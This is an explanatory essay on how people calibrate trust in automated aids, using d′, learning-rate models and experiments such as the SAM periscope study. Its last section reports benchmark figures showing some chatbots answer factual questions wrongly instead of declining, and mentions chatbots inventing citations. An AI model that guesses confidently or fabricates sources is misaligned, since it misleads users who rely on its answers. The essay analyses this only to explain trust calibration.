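The simplest measure of calibration is perceived reliability minus actual reliability. Someone who thinks an aid is right 75 per cent of the time when the true figure is 90 has a score of −15. In the 2022 experiments by Rieger and colleagues, participants' average estimates of reliability were between 75 and 85 per cent, although the aids were right on either nine or all ten cases. Because participants tended to underestimate their aids, losing more trust after an error would usually have made their estimates less accurate.

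*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people often underestimate imperfect aids, and suggests the perfect automation schema as a cause. Having seen only a few of an aid's recommendations could also explain some of the underestimation. Someone who starts by considering every level of reliability equally likely should estimate 92 per cent after ten correct recommendations out of ten, and 83 per cent after nine out of ten. However, the experimenters had told participants that the aid was more than 90 per cent reliable, so participants had reason to estimate higher than these figures.

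A user can have a perfect score on this measure and still use an aid badly. If an aid is right half the time, a user may know this exactly and still have no idea which half to accept. The second measure, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), compares how often the user accepts good advice with how often they accept bad advice:

d′ = z(share of good advice accepted) − z(share of bad advice accepted)

Here *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent about −1. A user who accepts 84 per cent of good advice and 16 per cent of bad advice has a d′ of about 2. A user who accepts both equally often has a d′ of 0, whether they accept nearly everything or nearly nothing.

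The next table shows three invented users of an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time. Each user is right 70 per cent of the time when they reject its advice.

| User | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | d′ | Correct answers per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 98% | 50% | 2.05 | 93 |
| Sceptical | 50% | 2% | 2.05 | 83 |
| Discerning | 98% | 2% | 4.11 | 96 |

The trusting and sceptical users are equally good at telling good advice from bad, but the sceptic gets ten fewer correct answers because they reject so much good advice. With an aid that is right only half the time, the sceptic would get 77 correct answers and the trusting user 67. A high d′ helps with any aid, but the best general level of trust depends on how often the aid is wrong.

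After an error, a user may become more suspicious of everything the aid recommends, or may learn which cases to doubt. General suspicion leaves d′ unchanged, but learning which cases to doubt raises it. A more reliable aid doesn't necessarily help people learn this. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people trusted a more reliable aid more and accepted more of its correct advice, but they were no better at rejecting its wrong advice.

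### A voice that signals uncertainty

In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, Carter, Loft and Visser (2023) used d′ to test whether human features help. Students viewed 96 ships through a simulated submarine periscope and judged whether each was a warship or a merchant vessel and which way it was heading. An aid called SAM gave advice, which they could accept or replace with their own answer. SAM was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. The analysis covered 93 people.

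SAM could be much more useful than its overall accuracy of 50 per cent suggests. A user who is right 70 per cent of the time in any weather would get 50 answers in 100 right by always following SAM, 70 by ignoring it, and 80 by following it only in clear weather. An error in fog is therefore a reason to distrust SAM in fog, but not in clear weather.

Some participants saw SAM pictured as a humanoid robot, which an earlier group had picked from ten robot images as the most competent and trustworthy. Others saw a camera lens. SAM's voice was either monotone or rose and fell like a person's. The rises and falls were random for one group, while for another the voice rose on whichever part of the answer was wrong (the type of ship or its heading) and fell on anything that was right.

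| Voice | Human likeness | Rated trust | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | 0.93 | 4.55 | 2.06 |
| Random inflection | 1.65 | 4.90 | 2.16 |
| Meaningful inflection | 2.02 | 5.39 | 4.54 |

A user would get a d′ of 2.06 by accepting about 85 per cent of good advice and 15 per cent of bad, and a d′ of 4.54 by accepting about 99 per cent of good advice and 1 per cent of bad. The meaningful voice therefore nearly eliminated both misuse and disuse. The picture had no detectable effect, with a d′ of 3.06 for the robot and 2.87 for the lens.

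The pictures were a weak test of anthropomorphism because participants did not rate the robot as more humanlike than the lens, although a separate group of 17 people who saw both pictures did. The random voice was a better test because people found it more humanlike than the monotone. It did not improve their d′, which supports Carter and colleagues' view that human features improve calibration only if they help people predict errors.

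However, the experimenters had taught the group with the meaningful voice what its tones meant, and participants had to practise until they could tell the tones apart. The tones also tracked SAM's errors perfectly, so participants could have identified all the bad advice without looking at the ships. Real programs cannot detect their own errors so reliably, and if one could, its designer might simply make it withhold the wrong answers. If the tone had matched the truth only 85 per cent of the time, a user who followed the tone alone would have had a d′ of about 2.07, no better than that of the people who heard a monotone and had to judge by the weather and the ship. Such a signal would help only if users combined it with what they could already see.

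Carter and colleagues also conclude that being able to predict an aid's errors matters more for calibration than the aid's reliability. Their experiment can't show this, because SAM was equally reliable in every group. The experiment also didn't include a plain signal for comparison, so, as with the shrugging cartoon character in the car, the benefit may have nothing to do with the signal being humanlike.

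The questionnaire would have been a poor guide to which voice was best. Trust ratings were clearly higher for the meaningful voice than for the monotone. There was almost no evidence that they were higher for the meaningful voice than for the random voice, although d′ was more than twice as high with the meaningful voice. Among people who heard the random voice, those who said they trusted SAM more were no better at deciding when to follow it.

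People who heard the meaningful voice were also better at using SAM's advice on the last 16 ships than on the first 16, while those who heard random inflections did not improve. Participants received feedback after every ship, so each error that followed a rising tone gave them another reason to rely on the tone. An error that users expected can help them use an aid better, and it should do little to reduce their trust.

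### Explanations that raise trust in good and poor aids

SAM's meaningful voice gave a warning about each ship, but organisations often give users only a general explanation of why an aid might be wrong. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students again looked for camouflaged soldiers with an automated aid. Students considered the aid trustworthy at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they were told why the aid might err. This explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted.

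These studies are more direct evidence than the 2002 experiments that seeing errors can make people distrust a good machine, but they do not show that people would have been more forgiving of a human aid. They also show why it is a mistake to judge an explanation by how much trust it restores. If an explanation persuades the user who is right 70 per cent of the time alone to keep relying on the aid, that user gets 20 more answers right per 100 if the aid is right 90 per cent of the time, and 20 fewer if it is right half the time. A hospital that gave the same reassuring explanation for all its programs would benefit only if most of the programs were good.

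Carter and colleagues told all their participants that SAM struggled in haze and fog, which is the more specific kind of information that Madhavan's group had recommended. This warning may be why even the people who heard a monotone had a d′ of about 2, but because every group received it, nobody knows how much it helped.

### How trust changes from one recommendation to the next

In the picture-recognition experiment by Yang and colleagues, a wrong recommendation lowered trust about three times as much as a correct one raised it. The average loss ranged from 3.7 to 5.0 points out of 100, and the average gain from 1.2 to 1.9, depending on whether participants were right before and after seeing the advice. When they were right both times, trust fell by 3.7 points after an error and rose by 1.2 after correct advice, compared with 4.2 and 1.6 when they were wrong both times.

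Errors can deserve more weight than successes, so this may not be an overreaction. If a user is trying to tell whether an aid is right 90 per cent of the time or only half the time, an error multiplies the odds that it is the less reliable kind by five, while a correct recommendation divides them by only 1.8. It therefore takes about three correct recommendations to cancel one error. Other levels of reliability would give a different ratio, so the close match with people's ratings is partly luck. But when an aid is usually right, its errors are rarer than its successes and often more informative.

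Yang and colleagues interpret some of their results as bias. For example, correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it corrected a participant's mistake, but by only 1.2 when the participant had already been right. This difference could be rational, because advice that corrects a mistake is more useful than advice that confirms what the user already thought. It may also be better evidence of skill if the user found the picture difficult. Bad advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when it led participants to abandon a correct answer, but by 3.7 when they kept it. That difference is harder to justify, because the aid made the same error in both cases.

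Individual changes in trust were about the same size whether the aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. The least reliable aid made more errors, so trust in it fell more often. After forty trials, average trust was 56.6 for the 70 per cent aid, 73.8 for the 80 per cent aid and 81.6 for the 90 per cent aid. Participants reacted to each error without knowing how reliable their aid was, but they still ended up trusting the more reliable aids more.

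An aid's reliability can also change while someone is using it. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, analysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with an automated aid. After each recommendation, students learned whether it was correct and estimated the chance that the next one would be correct. In seven of the eight conditions, the aid's reliability changed without warning. Students' estimates moved towards the true figure but lagged behind it, and the latest recommendation had a large effect on them.

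Strickland and colleagues compared several mathematical models of how people form these estimates. In one of the simplest, a person adjusts their estimate after each recommendation by a fixed fraction of how wrong it was:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 for correct advice and 0 for wrong advice. The model that fitted best overall has two such estimates, one that changes slowly and one that changes fast. The person relies on the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the two are far apart, which suggests that something has changed.

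In one group, the average learning rates were 0.03 for the slow estimate and 0.35 for the fast one, and people switched from the slow estimate to the fast one when the two differed by more than 31 points. Suppose both estimates start at 90 per cent. After one error, the slow estimate is 87 per cent and the fast one is 59, so the person still uses the slow one and hardly reacts. After a second consecutive error, the estimates are 85 and 38 per cent, and the person's judgement drops to 38. After one correct recommendation, the estimates are within 31 points of each other again, and the judgement returns to 85.

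These are averages, and individuals differed a lot. Among people whose answers clearly favoured one model, 7 to 47 per cent, depending on the condition, seemed not to learn at all. At most 9 per cent fitted a model in which people give every past recommendation equal weight, which is the best method if an aid's reliability never changes.

Slow and fast learning both have drawbacks. Suppose an aid's reliability drops from 90 to 50 per cent, and its user is right 70 per cent of the time when working alone. With a learning rate of 0.03, the user needs about 23 recommendations to lower their estimate of the aid's reliability to 70 per cent, and following the aid until then gives them about five fewer correct answers than working alone. With a learning rate of 0.35, they would stop relying on the aid after one error, but they would also stop relying on a good aid whenever it made an ordinary mistake.

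However, a user who stops relying on a good aid loses little if they soon come back. The fast learner usually returns after one or two correct recommendations, so with an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time, they lose only about three correct answers per 100. If they abandoned the aid permanently, they would lose 20. But they can return only if they keep finding out whether the aid was right, as Strickland's participants did. A screener who switches a program off after an error gets no further evidence that it is good. It would often be better to leave it on and check its results for a while.

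People's trust in an aid does not always follow changes in its reliability. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, the aid became more reliable for one group and less reliable for another, but trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups or change significantly over time. Strickland's students may have paid closer attention to their aid's record because they had to predict its next answer, which is a more specific question than how much they trusted it.

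When the advice is a number, users can also rely on it partly. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, asked 89 people to estimate how much of a display was blue or orange. Participants then saw a program's estimate and could revise their own. Love and colleagues measured reliance as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (recommendation − first answer)

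Someone who first says 40, sees a recommendation of 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The most common strategy was to average the two estimates, giving the advice about the same weight whether it was close to the person's own answer or far from it. Averaging limits the damage from any one error but gives no extra protection against absurd advice. At a weight of 0.5, a recommendation 50 points above the person's own estimate raises their answer by 25 points.

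### One belief about "AI"

Someone who catches a chatbot inventing a citation may become more suspicious of AI in general, but current models differ too much for a single belief about "AI" to be well calibrated. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests them on factual questions that they can decline to answer. Of the questions a model does not answer correctly, it measures the share that the model answers wrongly rather than partially or not at all. In October 2026, this rate was 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 per cent for its Gemini 4 Carbon. In November, it was 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

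These rates are wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all its answers. Imagine two models that each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and never give partial answers. If the first answers 4 per cent of the remaining 40 questions wrongly and the second 59 per cent, and both decline the rest, they give about 2 and 24 wrong answers. The first model is therefore right in 97 per cent of the answers it gives, and the second in 72 per cent. A user who expected 85 per cent from any AI would underestimate the first by about 12 points and overestimate the second by about 13.

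A model with a high guessing rate can still be useful. GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than any other model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so it could be a good choice for someone who can check its answers. A model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of zero, so a low rate alone isn't enough to make a model useful.

Beliefs about one company's models can also go out of date quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the guessing rate had fallen from 92 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The later figure for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59 per cent, but Artificial Analysis had removed some of the easier questions from the test in October, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that guessing had become more common.

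When a model declines to answer, it warns the user about that particular question, much as SAM's rising tone did for each ship. If a user has learned that a model usually declines when it lacks the answer, they have good reason to trust the answers it gives. If the model usually guesses, the user has to look for other signs of error, such as a missing source. An invented citation is a good reason to check the same model's other citations, but it is weak evidence about another company's model.
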